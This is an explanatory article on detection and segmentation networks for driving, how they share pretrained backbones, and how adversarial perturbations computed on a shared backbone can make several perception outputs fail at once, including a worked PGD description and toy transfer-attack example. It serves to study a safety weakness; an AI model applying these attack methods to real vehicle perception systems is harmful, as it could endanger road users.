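# Object detection and semantic segmentation in driving, and how shared pretrained backbones affect their vulnerability

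## What driving perception models do and how they are trained

Self-driving and driver-assistance systems use object detection and semantic segmentation to interpret camera images. An object detector finds the objects in an image and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence score. A segmentation network gives every pixel a class. Both are neural networks, and they usually have the same two parts. A *backbone* turns the image into grids of numbers called feature maps, and a *head* turns the feature maps into boxes or pixel labels. Developers usually take a backbone already trained on a large general collection of images and adapt it to driving, rather than train one from scratch. Many perception functions can therefore share one backbone, and a weakness in it could in principle affect all of them.

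### One street, two outputs

A car's forward camera might capture a cyclist passing a parked van and two pedestrians close together at the kerb. A detector returns a list with a separate entry for the cyclist, the van and each pedestrian. The cyclist's entry might be "cyclist" with a confidence score of 0.91 and four numbers for the edges of the box. A segmentation network labels every pixel with a class such as road, pavement, car, person or sky, so a 1280 by 720 frame gets 921,600 labels. Both pedestrians get the same label, so where they overlap, their pixels merge into one patch of "person".

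The planner, the software that picks the car's path and speed, needs both boxes and pixel labels. Boxes show which objects to avoid, and following a box from frame to frame lets the planner estimate where a cyclist, for example, is heading. Pixel labels show where the road ends, where the kerb runs and which lines bound the lane. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which presents a collection of 100,000 labelled driving videos from the United States, describes lane markings as critical for working out the car's position and planning its path. Its lane labels also cover kerbs and crosswalks. The dataset labels the drivable area too, dividing it into the lane where the car has priority and the lanes it could change into. These look identical in the image, so telling them apart requires information from the whole scene, including the other vehicles. A network that segments drivable area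 draws no boxes, but it still has to account for a parked van because the car cannot use a lane that another vehicle occupies.

Newer systems often produce these outputs in three dimensions or on an overhead map. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), for example, describes one perception head that detects objects in 3D, marks occupied space and segments the road map. Errors still have much the same consequences. A missed object leaves an obstacle out of the planner's input, and a mislabeled patch of surface puts the edge of the road in the wrong place.

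### How researchers score them

Both tasks measure overlap with *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area shared by the prediction and the truth divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around the cyclist is 100 pixels square, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

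*AP50* is a detector's average precision (AP) when a box counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. To compute it, one ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Suppose the test images contain four cyclists and the detector returns five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. It finds two cyclists at a precision of 1 and a third at 0.75, and the one it misses counts as 0, so its AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision-recall curve. The mean AP over all classes is *mAP*, though papers often call this mean AP50 too.

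COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, is stricter because it averages the results of this calculation over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box above would pass at four of the ten thresholds. Readers therefore need to know both the dataset and the threshold to interpret a detection score.

For segmentation the simplest measure is *pixel accuracy*, the share of pixels with the right label. It can flatter a bad network. Imagine an image of 1,000 pixels, 900 of road and 100 of pedestrian, and a network that labels everything road. Its pixel accuracy is 90 percent. *Mean IoU* (mIoU) exposes the failure, because it computes an IoU for each class and then averages over the classes. For one class, with TP the pixels that the network correctly gives to it, FP those that it wrongly gives to it and FN those that it misses,

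IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Here road has an IoU of 900/1,000 and pedestrian has an IoU of 0, so the mIoU is 0.45. If the network then labels 60 of the pedestrian pixels correctly and makes no new mistakes, pixel accuracy rises only to 96 percent, but mIoU rises to about 0.78.

Even mIoU can be misleading for driving. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, point out that it favours objects that fill a large part of the image, so within the class "person", one pedestrian close to the camera can outweigh several distant ones. Scores on thin structures also depend on the width of the labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RMT-PPAD*, found that earlier work had trained networks on lane lines 8 pixels wide and then tested them against lines 2 pixels wide. A network that perfectly reproduced the 8-pixel lines would score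 an IoU of 2/8, or 25 percent. They widened the test labels to match, and their own network scored 56.8 percent IoU on lane lines, compared with 92.6 percent mIoU on drivable area.

### Why developers reuse backbones

*Pretraining* is the initial training of a backbone on a large, general image collection. *Fine-tuning* is further training of all or part of the network on the task at hand. A *frozen backbone* is one whose weights developers leave unchanged while they train only the head.

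For years, backbones were usually pretrained on ImageNet, a very large set of photographs labelled by what they show. In an early example, *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) took a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and replaced its final layer with one that scored 21 classes at each position of the feature map. They then enlarged this coarse map of scores to the size of the image. Training only the new layer gave a mean IoU of 45.4 percent on a benchmark of everyday objects, about three quarters of the 59.4 percent they reached by fine-tuning all layers. They considered training from scratch infeasible because the original classifiers had taken so long to train.

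This habit lasted in large part because labelling takes so much work. Cityscapes contains 5,000 finely labelled street images, and Cordts and colleagues report that each took more than an hour and a half to label and check. That is more than 7,500 hours of work for a dataset that is tiny compared with ImageNet. Boxes take less work than pixel labels, and BDD100K has boxes on 100,000 frames but pixel labels on only 10,000.

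Later backbones are pretrained without labels. In *self-supervised* learning, the training signal comes from the images themselves. A large backbone pretrained on very many images for use in many tasks is called a *vision foundation model*. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained one with 6.7 billion parameters, mostly on 1,689 million images selected from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. The method takes several crops of an image, passes them through two versions of the network, and trains one version to match the other's output. A second objective hides patches of the image and trains the network to predict their features. The training data also included some street-level photographs, so the model had some exposure to roads during pretraining.

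Siméoni and colleagues then froze the backbone and trained separate heads on it. The detector reached an mAP of 66.1 on COCO, against 66.0 for the best fully fine-tuned model in their comparison. The segmentation network reached an mIoU of 63.0 on ADE20K, a benchmark of general scenes, matching the best earlier system. These margins are too small to show that freezing is better, but they show that it need no longer reduce accuracy, at least with a backbone of that size on general photographs. As recently as 2022, Yamada and Otani wrote in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* that freezing was not common practice for these tasks because fine-tuning the whole network generally worked better.

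The limited computing power on board a car is another reason to share features between tasks. Wang and colleagues note that running a separate model for each task takes a lot of computation, and that perception has to keep up with a camera taking about 30 frames a second. Their network runs at 32.6 frames a second, computing shared features once and using them to predict boxes, drivable area and lane lines. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *YOLOP*, had already built a network with one encoder and three decoders that ran at 23 frames a second on a small embedded computer.

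Driving research in 2026 relies heavily on reusing pretrained models. According to *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), camera-based 3D perception commonly starts from general-purpose image backbones. *S2Planner* (2026) feeds DINOv3 features to a driving planner. *DriveZero* (2026) argues that no single foundation model covers everything a car needs, and it distils several into one driving backbone by training it to imitate them. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) attaches four heads to a frozen backbone, for the car's path, speed, position and collision risk, and finds that pretraining on driving video beats pretraining on general video in nearly every comparison. Systems that look independent can also share components. In the experiments of *ROSE-Drive* (2026), three driving models from different projects all use perception from the same family, and two of them use detection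 and map-segmentation heads from a single pretrained checkpoint. All of these are research systems, so they show what researchers find convenient more than what production cars run.

How much a detector and a segmentation network share weaknesses depends a good deal on how they share a backbone. A developer can copy one pretrained backbone into both networks and fine-tune them separately, which makes their weights diverge. Alternatively, the car can run a *multi-task network*, in which a single backbone supplies both heads with the same feature maps in every frame.

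### Inputs built to cause errors

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, often by an amount too small for a person to notice. Finding one is an optimisation problem. Let x be the image, y the correct answer, f the network and L its loss, the number that training tries to make small. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

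maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε is called the *perturbation budget*. Ordinary images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers give ε in units of 1/255. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark attack. Training computes how the loss changes with the network's weights. PGD computes how it changes with the pixels, and repeats one update:

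δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε).

Each round of the attack computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves the value by a small step α in that direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget ε. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, use 20 rounds with α at a quarter of ε. At a budget of 8, each round moves a value by 2, so a value can reach its limit in four rounds, leaving sixteen in which it can still change direction. Li and colleagues found that earlier defences of detectors had looked strong partly because the tests used steps that were too coarse.

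The same attack method works on any output that has a loss. A segmentation network's loss sums the errors over all pixels. A detector's loss adds a term for wrong classes to a term for misplaced boxes, and an attacker can target either or both.

PGD gives a lower bound on the damage an attack can do, so a better attack may still succeed where PGD fails. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around an image and kept reaching similar loss values, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments on small images support the conjecture but don't prove it.

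Their defence turns the attack into a part of training. *Adversarial training* looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the worst inputs the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

The developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the weights on the altered versions. This multiplies the computation, because each weight update first requires several PGD steps. An *adversarially pretrained backbone* is one trained this way during pretraining, before anyone attached a driving head to it.

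Several other terms describe how an error arises. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model's weights and uses them to compute the perturbation. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. In 2017, Mądry's adversarially trained network for small photographs kept 46 percent accuracy against white-box PGD and 64 percent against transferred examples. A *physical patch* is a printed pattern that an attacker places in the scene, where it has to work through a camera at changing distances and in changing light. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a chosen trigger. *Common corruptions* are ordinary damage, such as noise, blur, fog or snow, that occurs without an attacker. Yamada and Otani test fifteen simulated types.

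Many papers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both corruptions and attacks, which causes some confusion. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) uses "robustness" for ordinary degradation and "security" for deliberate attack. The distinction is useful because a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

### The question, and what could answer it

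Perception functions that reuse the same backbone may fail in the same way, so a car could lose the backup that one function provides for another. Pulfer and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers were in effect sharing one backbone across many applications, and that hardly anyone had studied how an attack on it affects several tasks at once. Suppose the detector misses a cyclist in one frame out of a hundred, and the segmentation network mislabels her equally often. Both fail together in one frame out of ten thousand if their errors are independent, but in one out of a hundred if their errors always coincide, in which case the second network offers no protection.

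When systems that share a backbone fail together, the backbone is not necessarily the cause. Thick fog, for example, can hide a cyclist from two networks that have nothing in common. A convincing study needs to compare the same heads on different backbones, or apply the same disturbance to systems that share a backbone and systems that don't. Experiments that swap the backbone and keep the task fixed come closest to this. Attacks computed from a public backbone, without knowledge of the head, test whether access to the shared part is enough to break systems others have built on it. Poisoned models test whether planted behaviour survives fine-tuning. Mathematical analysis and white-box attacks can show that a shared failure is possible, though a white-box attacker knows more than most real attackers would. Benchmarks of road images, tests with printed objects and crash records are progressively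 closer to actual driving, but they give less control over the cause. Investigators would also need to know which backbone a car was running before they could attribute a crash to it.

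## How detection and segmentation networks are built on the same kind of backbone

To separate a weakness in the backbone from one in the head, we need to know what each part does to an image. For example, a street photograph at the Cityscapes size of 1,024 pixels high and 2,048 wide might contain a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall. With a focal length of 2,200 pixels, roughly that of the Cityscapes camera, a person 1.75 metres tall appears 50 pixels tall at 77 metres. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in under three seconds, so the planner has to account for her.

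A detector and a segmentation network can process this photograph identically until a late stage. Li and colleagues point out that researchers develop backbones largely separately from the parts specific to detection. A developer can therefore combine a new backbone with an old head, or use the same backbone with both a detection head and a segmentation head.

### The backbone

ResNet, the default backbone for years, is a convolutional network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, usually 3 by 3, across the image and computes each output value from the positions under the grid. ResNet groups its convolutions into blocks, and each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The blocks form four stages. Each stage after the first halves the height and width of the feature map and doubles the number of values at each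 position (in the common ResNet-50, from 256 in the first stage to 2,048 in the last). The *stride* of a map is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions.

| Stride | Feature map (height × width) | Cells the pedestrian covers (width × height) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 × 512 | 5 × 12.5 |
| 8 | 128 × 256 | 2.5 × 6.25 |
| 16 | 64 × 128 | 1.25 × 3.1 |
| 32 | 32 × 64 | 0.6 × 1.6 |

Early stages respond mostly to edges and textures. Later stages respond to parts and whole objects, because each of their cells draws on a larger area of the image. This makes small objects hard to represent. At stride 32, where the features are most abstract, the pedestrian's box has about the area of a single cell, and the features mix her with the pavement and the wall behind her. At stride 4, about sixty cells cover her, but each captures little more than a piece of her outline.

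Swin is a transformer with the same four strides. Transformers update the features at each position using *attention*, a weighted average of the features at other positions, with weights computed from the features themselves. Swin starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, restricts attention to small windows, shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, and merges neighbouring patches between stages. Its four feature maps have the same layout as ResNet's, so the same heads work with both.

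A plain vision transformer (ViT) has no such stages and keeps the same resolution in every layer. It cuts the image into patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels square, and every patch can attend to every other patch in each layer. With 16-pixel patches, the example photograph becomes 8,192 patches, and the pedestrian covers about 1.25 by 3.1 of them. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are mostly backbones of this kind. Siméoni and colleagues call the patch size a fundamental problem for segmentation and add an adapter that builds finer maps beside the frozen transformer. *detrex* (2023), a benchmark of transformer-based detectors on several backbones, found that those with a ViT also took longer to converge.

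### From features to boxes

Most detectors first combine the backbone's stages into a *feature pyramid*. The network doubles the size of the stride-32 map, adds it to a processed copy of the stride-16 map, and repeats this down to stride 8 or 4, so the fine maps carry some of what the coarse stages recognised. A plain vision transformer provides only one map, which the detector resizes to make the pyramid. *Objectives Matter* (2023) did this with several frozen transformers and trained the same detector on each, so differences in the results came from what the backbones had learned in pretraining. A backbone pretrained to fill in hidden patches gave better boxes and masks than two pretrained to match different views of an image.

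*Two-stage* detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object and then examine each one. In a common configuration, the proposal network places boxes of three shapes (square, wide and tall) at every cell of five pyramid levels, which makes 523,776 candidate boxes for the example photograph. The tall box on the finest level measures about 23 by 45 pixels and, if centred on the pedestrian, has an IoU of 0.81 with her true box. The network scores how likely each candidate is to contain an object, adjusts the boxes' edges and keeps the best thousand or so.

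For each surviving proposal, the head resamples the features inside the box to a fixed grid, often 7 by 7 cells, and predicts a class and a correction to the box. Two of the correction's four numbers shift the centre, in units of the box's width and height, and the other two rescale the sides on a logarithmic scale. To turn the 22.6 by 45.3 candidate into the true 20 by 50 box, the network has to predict log(20/22.6) = −0.12 for the width and log(50/45.3) = 0.10 for the height.

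Several proposals usually end up on the same person, so the detector must remove duplicates. *Non-maximum suppression* keeps the most confident box and deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set IoU, often 0.5. It can also delete correct boxes. If a second pedestrian of the same size walks 6 pixels to the side of the first, their true boxes have an IoU of 0.54, so with a threshold of 0.5, a detector that locates both perfectly will still return only one.

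*One-stage* detectors skip the proposals. In FCOS, every cell of the pyramid predicts a class and the distances from its position to the four edges of the surrounding object's box. FCOS assigns objects to levels by size, so the pedestrian belongs to the stride-8 level, where about 15 cells fall inside her box. The YOLO family works similarly and is popular where computing power is limited. Most one-stage detectors still need a step that removes duplicate detections.

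DETR treats detection as *set prediction*. It passes the feature map through further attention layers and uses a fixed number of *queries* (100 in the original), each of which can return one object or "nothing". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one query to minimise the total error, and the loss penalises every other query that reports an object. The queries therefore learn not to report the same object twice, so DETR needs no duplicate removal. A later detector, *DINO* (2022), which is unrelated to the DINOv2 and DINOv3 backbones, keeps this general design, with a ResNet-50 or Swin backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

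The original DETR reads only the stride-32 map, which hurts its detection of small objects. COCO counts an object as small if its area is below 32 by 32 pixels, and the pedestrian just qualifies. In *detrex*'s tests, DETR had an AP of 61.1 on large objects and 20.7 on small ones. Deformable DETR, which samples features from several strides, scored 63.0 on large objects and 30.7 on small ones with a tenth of the training. It differs from DETR in other ways as well, but its gain is much larger on small objects, where one would expect finer maps to help.

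### From features to pixel labels

In the fully convolutional network of Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, the coarse map of class scores limits the detail. At stride 32, the example photograph has 2,048 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels, so the pedestrian's outline is lost. The network recovers some detail by adding scores from the maps at strides 16 and 8.

DeepLab keeps the map finer from the start by removing some of the backbone's downsampling. It then spreads out the weights of later filters, a technique called *dilated convolution*, so that each filter still covers a wide area. A 3 by 3 filter with a dilation of 18 still has nine weights, but it spans 37 cells, or 592 pixels at stride 16. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) describes the DeepLabv3+ version, in which filters with dilations of 6, 12 and 18 process the backbone's output in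 parallel to capture context at several scales. A decoder then combines the result with features taken directly from an early stage to sharpen the boundaries.

Kamann and Rother also trained DeepLabv3+ with several backbones and tested it on clean Cityscapes images. It scored 72.0 percent mIoU with the small MobileNet-V2, 76.6 with ResNet-50 and 78.6 with the largest backbone, Xception-71. An older fully convolutional network scored 66.7.

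UPerNet is even closer to a detector. It averages the coarsest feature map over regions of several sizes, builds a feature pyramid, and combines all the levels to label the pixels. SegFormer's transformer backbone has already mixed information from distant parts of the image, so its decoder is simpler and only resizes the four maps to match, joins them, and classifies each position.

With a strong enough backbone, even that may be more than the task needs. Siméoni and colleagues trained a single linear layer on frozen features and reached 81.1 percent mIoU on Cityscapes with DINOv3 and 75.6 percent with DINOv2. The comparison with DeepLabv3+ is rough, since the tests used different image sizes and the DINOv3 backbone is very large. Still, a linear layer can only combine features the backbone has already computed, so nearly all the recognition in such a system happens in the backbone.

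Mask2Former brings the two tasks together. Like DETR it has a fixed set of queries, but each query returns a class and a mask instead of a class and a box. A decoder gives every position on a fine map a vector, and the query's own vector is compared with each of them by a dot product to decide which positions belong to its mask. To get a semantic segmentation, the network adds up the queries' votes at each pixel:

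score of class c at pixel i = sum over queries q of p_q(c) · m_q(i),

where p_q(c) is the probability that query q gives to class c and m_q(i) is the value of its mask at pixel i. The pixel takes the class with the highest score. With one query per object, the same machinery separates the two pedestrians at the kerb, whom ordinary semantic segmentation would merge.

*Mask DINO* (2022) adds mask prediction to the DINO detector, so one design covers both tasks. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it averaged 47.7 percent mIoU on ADE20K, against 46.1 for Mask2Former. These heads have so much in common with DETR that a shared backbone may not be the only reason a detector and a segmentation network fail alike.

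### What a missed pedestrian does to each score

A segmentation network classifies each of the 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 pixels in the example photograph. The pedestrian's box contains 1,000 of those pixels, about 0.05 percent, and her silhouette contains fewer. If the network labels her as road, pixel accuracy falls by less than 0.05 percentage points. A detector that misses her loses one whole object, and if she is the only pedestrian in the image, its recall for pedestrians drops from 1 to 0.

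Missing the distant pedestrian can also have little effect on mean IoU. If another pedestrian stands close to the camera and covers 100,000 pixels, missing the distant one lowers the image's IoU for "person" only from 1 to 0.99.

The same imbalance affects training. *Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation of Different Objects* (Schuster, 2025), a master's thesis from Vienna, uses typical losses for both tasks. Its segmentation loss averages the error over all pixels, so the pedestrian accounts for at most 0.05 percent of the terms. Its detection loss averages over candidate boxes that match a real object. In a scene with ten objects, the pedestrian might account for a few percent of this loss, or a tenth if every object matched the same number of candidates. Detection training therefore favors backbone features that reveal small, distant people much more strongly than segmentation training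 does.

His results also show that pixel accuracy can miss much of a drop in segmentation quality. When he trained a segmentation head on a frozen ResNet-18 trained for detection, mIoU was 14.6 percent lower than for a network trained on segmentation throughout, while pixel accuracy was only 2.1 percent lower. Comparisons of how badly an attack hurts a detector and a segmentation network should therefore use at least mIoU, and preferably the IoU for people on its own.

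### Three ways of sharing a backbone

A developer who needs both bounding boxes and pixel labels can fine-tune two copies of a pretrained backbone separately, freeze one backbone and train only the heads, or train one backbone jointly with both heads. With a frozen or jointly trained backbone, both heads receive the same features. Schuster compared all three arrangements on a 20-class subset of COCO, using 320 by 320 pixel images and small backbones suited to embedded computers. The table gives his scores for two of the four backbones, in percent. The mAP is the strict COCO version.

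| Arrangement | ResNet-18: mAP | ResNet-18: mIoU | EfficientNetV2-S: mAP | EfficientNetV2-S: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, fully fine-tuned | 24.0 | 51.0 | 31.4 | 61.0 |
| Frozen ImageNet backbone | 18.4 | 43.4 | 19.0 | 46.6 |
| Frozen except for bias terms | 19.2 | 48.6 | 24.6 | 59.8 |
| Trained jointly with both heads | 28.2 | 56.2 | 34.4 | 64.5 |

Freezing the backbone reduced accuracy a lot here, especially for detection. By contrast, DINOv3's frozen features matched the best fine-tuned systems, so the loss from freezing seems to depend heavily on how good the backbone is. Schuster also tried unfreezing only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. With EfficientNetV2-S, this recovered nearly all of the lost segmentation accuracy and about half of the lost detection accuracy. But it gives up the main computational saving, because once each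 task has its own biases, the two tasks no longer share the same features and the car has to run the backbone twice.

Joint training gave the best accuracy on both tasks with all four backbones. On an embedded NVIDIA Orin computer, the joint EfficientNetV2-S network took 19.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 35.7 for running the two separate networks one after the other, and it had 21.4 million parameters instead of 41.6 million. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from the labels, because the joint network is trained on both boxes and masks, while each separate network is trained on only one. The images were small everyday photographs, so the exact gains may not carry over to road scenes.

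Driving researchers have used joint networks for years. *An Exploratory Study of Frequency-Aware Task Weighting for YOLOv8-Based Unified Driving Perception* (2026) lists MultiNet, YOLOP, YOLOPv2 and HybridNets as representative designs. *AurigaNet* (2026) similarly has one encoder (a backbone and a feature pyramid) shared by three heads for road users, drivable area and lanes. NavInfo's *UniNet* also predicts depth and separates individual objects.

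The savings on road images are similar to Schuster's. *TwinMixing* (2026) compares one very small network that segments both drivable area and lanes with two separate networks, one for each task. The joint network needs 3.95 billion operations per image instead of 7.00 billion. It scores 92.3 percent mIoU on drivable area, against 92.4 for the separate network, and 33.5 percent IoU on lanes, against 33.2. Both tasks are segmentation, so this is an easy case for sharing.

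Joint training can also lower performance. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a seesaw effect, in which improving one task makes another worse. *PoseDriver* (2026) trained one network to find key points on pedestrians, animals, cars and lanes. With ShuffleNetV2, a small backbone, this joint network scored on average 9.7 points lower than networks trained for each task alone. Changing how the backbone normalises its features helped the joint network but made the single-task networks considerably worse. A small backbone may lack the capacity for several tasks at once.

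### Overhead maps and occupancy grids

A planner works in metres, so many current systems convert camera features into a *bird's-eye view* (BEV), a grid seen from above with the car at a fixed position. The backbone still processes ordinary images, and a further module maps its features onto the grid before they reach the heads.

There are two common ways to move camera features onto a bird's-eye-view grid. Lift-Splat-Shoot starts from the image. For each feature cell, it predicts a probability for each of many distances, places copies of the feature along the camera's line of sight weighted by those probabilities, and sums the copies that land in each grid cell. If the network assigns similar probabilities to a pedestrian being 70 or 80 metres away, her features end up in both places. BEVFormer starts from the grid. Each grid cell has a query attached to a few points in space, and the network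 projects those points into the camera images and collects the features there.

*Occupancy* models divide space into small cubes called voxels and predict whether each is occupied and by what. *Foundation4D* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a driving model from NVIDIA, divides a space 120 metres by 60 metres and 8 metres high into 7.2 million voxels, each 20 centimetres on a side. A standing person fills about 55 of them, or less than a thousandth of one percent, so the problem of small objects is even worse here than in the image. On NVIDIA's benchmark, the model's IoU for people is 8.3 percent in the first 50 metres ahead and 0.8 percent between 50 and 100 metres, where the example pedestrian would be. Those scores also count space hidden behind other objects, which no camera can see, so some of the error is unavoidable.

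In the same model, one DINOv2-type encoder processes the images from all the cameras, and further attention layers combine the resulting features across cameras and over time. Separate heads then use these shared features to produce 3D boxes, occupancy, and geometry (depth and camera positions). The detection head has 900 queries. Each query projects points into the camera views to collect features, and training pairs queries with real objects as in DETR.

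Zhou and colleagues trained every combination of the three tasks for the same number of steps. Detection scored 40.9 percent mAP when trained alone and 42.1 when trained with both other tasks. Occupancy scored 11.0 percent mIoU alone, 11.8 with geometry, and 10.5 with detection. The occupancy-only run left out one of the datasets because it had no occupancy labels, so its score isn't perfectly comparable with the others. The results still suggest that closely related driving tasks don't always benefit from the same features.

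Developers still share the encoder and attention layers because these take much longer to run than the occupancy or detection head. For 24 time steps from six cameras, the shared layers take about 3.5 seconds on a data-centre GPU, the occupancy head 1.1 seconds and the detection head 0.09 seconds. A separate detector of the same design would need another 3.5 seconds to run its own encoder and attention layers. With every head running, including one that reconstructs the scene for simulation, the model takes 9.7 seconds to process those 144 images, which is far too slow for a moving car.

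### Foundation models as driving backbones

Size is the main obstacle to using these backbones on the road. According to Siméoni and colleagues, the smallest DINOv3 transformer has 21 million parameters and needs 63 billion operations to process an image of 512 by 512 pixels. The 300-million-parameter version needs 721 billion, and the full model needs 14,515 billion. The example photograph has eight times as many pixels, so the 300-million-parameter version would need at least 5,800 billion operations for each frame from each camera.

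The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) concludes that developers more often use foundation models to train lighter networks or to label data automatically than to run them in the car. *RCDINO* (2025) added DINOv2 features to a detector that combines radar and cameras, which raised mAP by 0.7 points but nearly doubled the running time. *DinoLink* (2026) runs DINOv2 at the roadside or in the car and sends compressed features to a detector on a server.

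Researchers keep trying frozen backbones because their features reduce the training needed and may cope better with unfamiliar conditions. *Revisiting Birds Eye View Perception Models with Frozen Foundation Models* (2025) used frozen DINOv2 and a depth model in Lift-Splat-Shoot and got better results from less training data. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) mentions several BEV systems that use frozen DINOv2 in the hope of handling bad weather. *The Constant Eye* (2026) freezes the DINOv3 backbone of a driving planner so that it can't learn visual shortcuts that happen to work on the training roads.

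The best pretraining for driving is less clear. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) presents a Swin backbone that learned from moving objects in video, and compares it with other backbones in the same BEV detector on nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving scenes recorded with six cameras. Among the large models, DINOv3 reached 48.3 percent mAP, the video-trained Swin 43.3, DINOv2 42.1 and a Swin pretrained on ImageNet 40.1. Among the small models, the video-trained Swin scored highest at 40.5, ahead of the ImageNet Swin at 38.0 and DINOv3 at 36.1. Swin and ViT differ in design as well as pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

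*Foundation4D* reports less favorable results for DINOv3. On the same nuScenes scenes, the RayDN detector scored 49.9 percent with a large DINOv3 backbone and 54.1 percent with an older backbone that had already been trained to detect objects. GeoUP, the model from *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving*, scored 56.5 percent when trained on nuScenes alone, and *Foundation4D* scored 60.9 percent. The DINOv3 figure comes from GeoUP's developers, who reproduced RayDN, and the detectors, training data and number of video frames all vary across these results. A backbone's rank evidently depends a good deal on the rest of the system.

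The backbones in these comparisons are less independent than they look. GeoUP starts from VGGT, a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs, and Siméoni and colleagues note that VGGT starts from DINOv2. *Foundation4D* also uses a DINOv2-type encoder, as VGGT does. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model for nuScenes, they updated all the weights but set the image encoder's learning rate to 3 percent of the base rate, which tends to keep the encoder close to its starting weights. Two driving models listed with different backbones, such as "VGGT" and "DINOv2", can therefore share an ancestor. Carmakers publish too little about their networks for outsiders to trace where a production system's backbone came from.

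## Why shared features can make several outputs fail together

When several heads take the same feature maps as input, a change to the image can affect them only by changing those maps, so every head receives the same disturbance. Whether it causes errors in all of them depends on how each head uses the features.

### The backbone's part in every error

Write b for the backbone and h_k for head number k. The output for task k is then

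f_k(x) = h_k(b(x)).

The *Jacobian* of a function is the table of its slopes, which give the change in each output value for a small change in each input value. Let J_b be the backbone's Jacobian at the image x, and J_k the Jacobian of head k at the features b(x). For a small change δ to the image, the chain rule gives

f_k(x + δ) − f_k(x) ≈ J_k · J_b · δ.

The product J_b · δ is the shift in the features, and it is the same for every head. A pixel change that doesn't shift the features can't affect any head's output. If the backbone turns a tiny pixel change into a large feature shift, every head receives that large shift.

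Heads differ in the factor J_k. One head may give little weight to the features that moved, while the shift may harmlessly make a detection head more confident that a pedestrian is there. The formula is accurate only for very small changes because the slopes change as the image does, which is why PGD recomputes them in every round.

### A hundred pixels and one feature

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the backbone computes a single feature z, a weighted sum of the pixels with each weight either +0.1 or −0.1. On the clean image, z is 0.6. The detector scores "pedestrian" as 2z − 0.5 and the segmentation network as 1.5z − 0.3, and each reports a pedestrian if its score is positive. The clean scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so both report a pedestrian.

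An attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. To lower the feature z, he lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers z by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and together they lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4. The scores fall to −1.3 and −0.9, and both networks miss the pedestrian. The attacker knows the backbone's weights but nothing about either head. Reversing the sign of z works here because both heads treat a high z as evidence of a pedestrian.

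Random changes of the same size do far less because they mostly cancel out. With random signs, the typical shift is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. Even if that shift is in the harmful direction, the scores fall only to 0.5 and 0.45. The gap widens with image size, because the aligned shift grows with the number of pixels and the random one only with its square root. A Cityscapes photograph has about 6.3 million colour values. If a feature depended equally on all of them, an aligned change would shift it about 2,500 times as far as random noise typically would.

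Suppose a developer fine-tunes the backbone, which flips the signs of some weights but leaves z at 0.6 on the clean image. The attacker still has only the original backbone, so he reuses the old perturbation. Each weight that kept its sign still lowers the feature by 0.01, and each flipped weight raises it by 0.01.

| Weights that kept their sign | Drop in z | New z | Detection score | Segmentation score |
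|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| 90 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 69 | 0.38 | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

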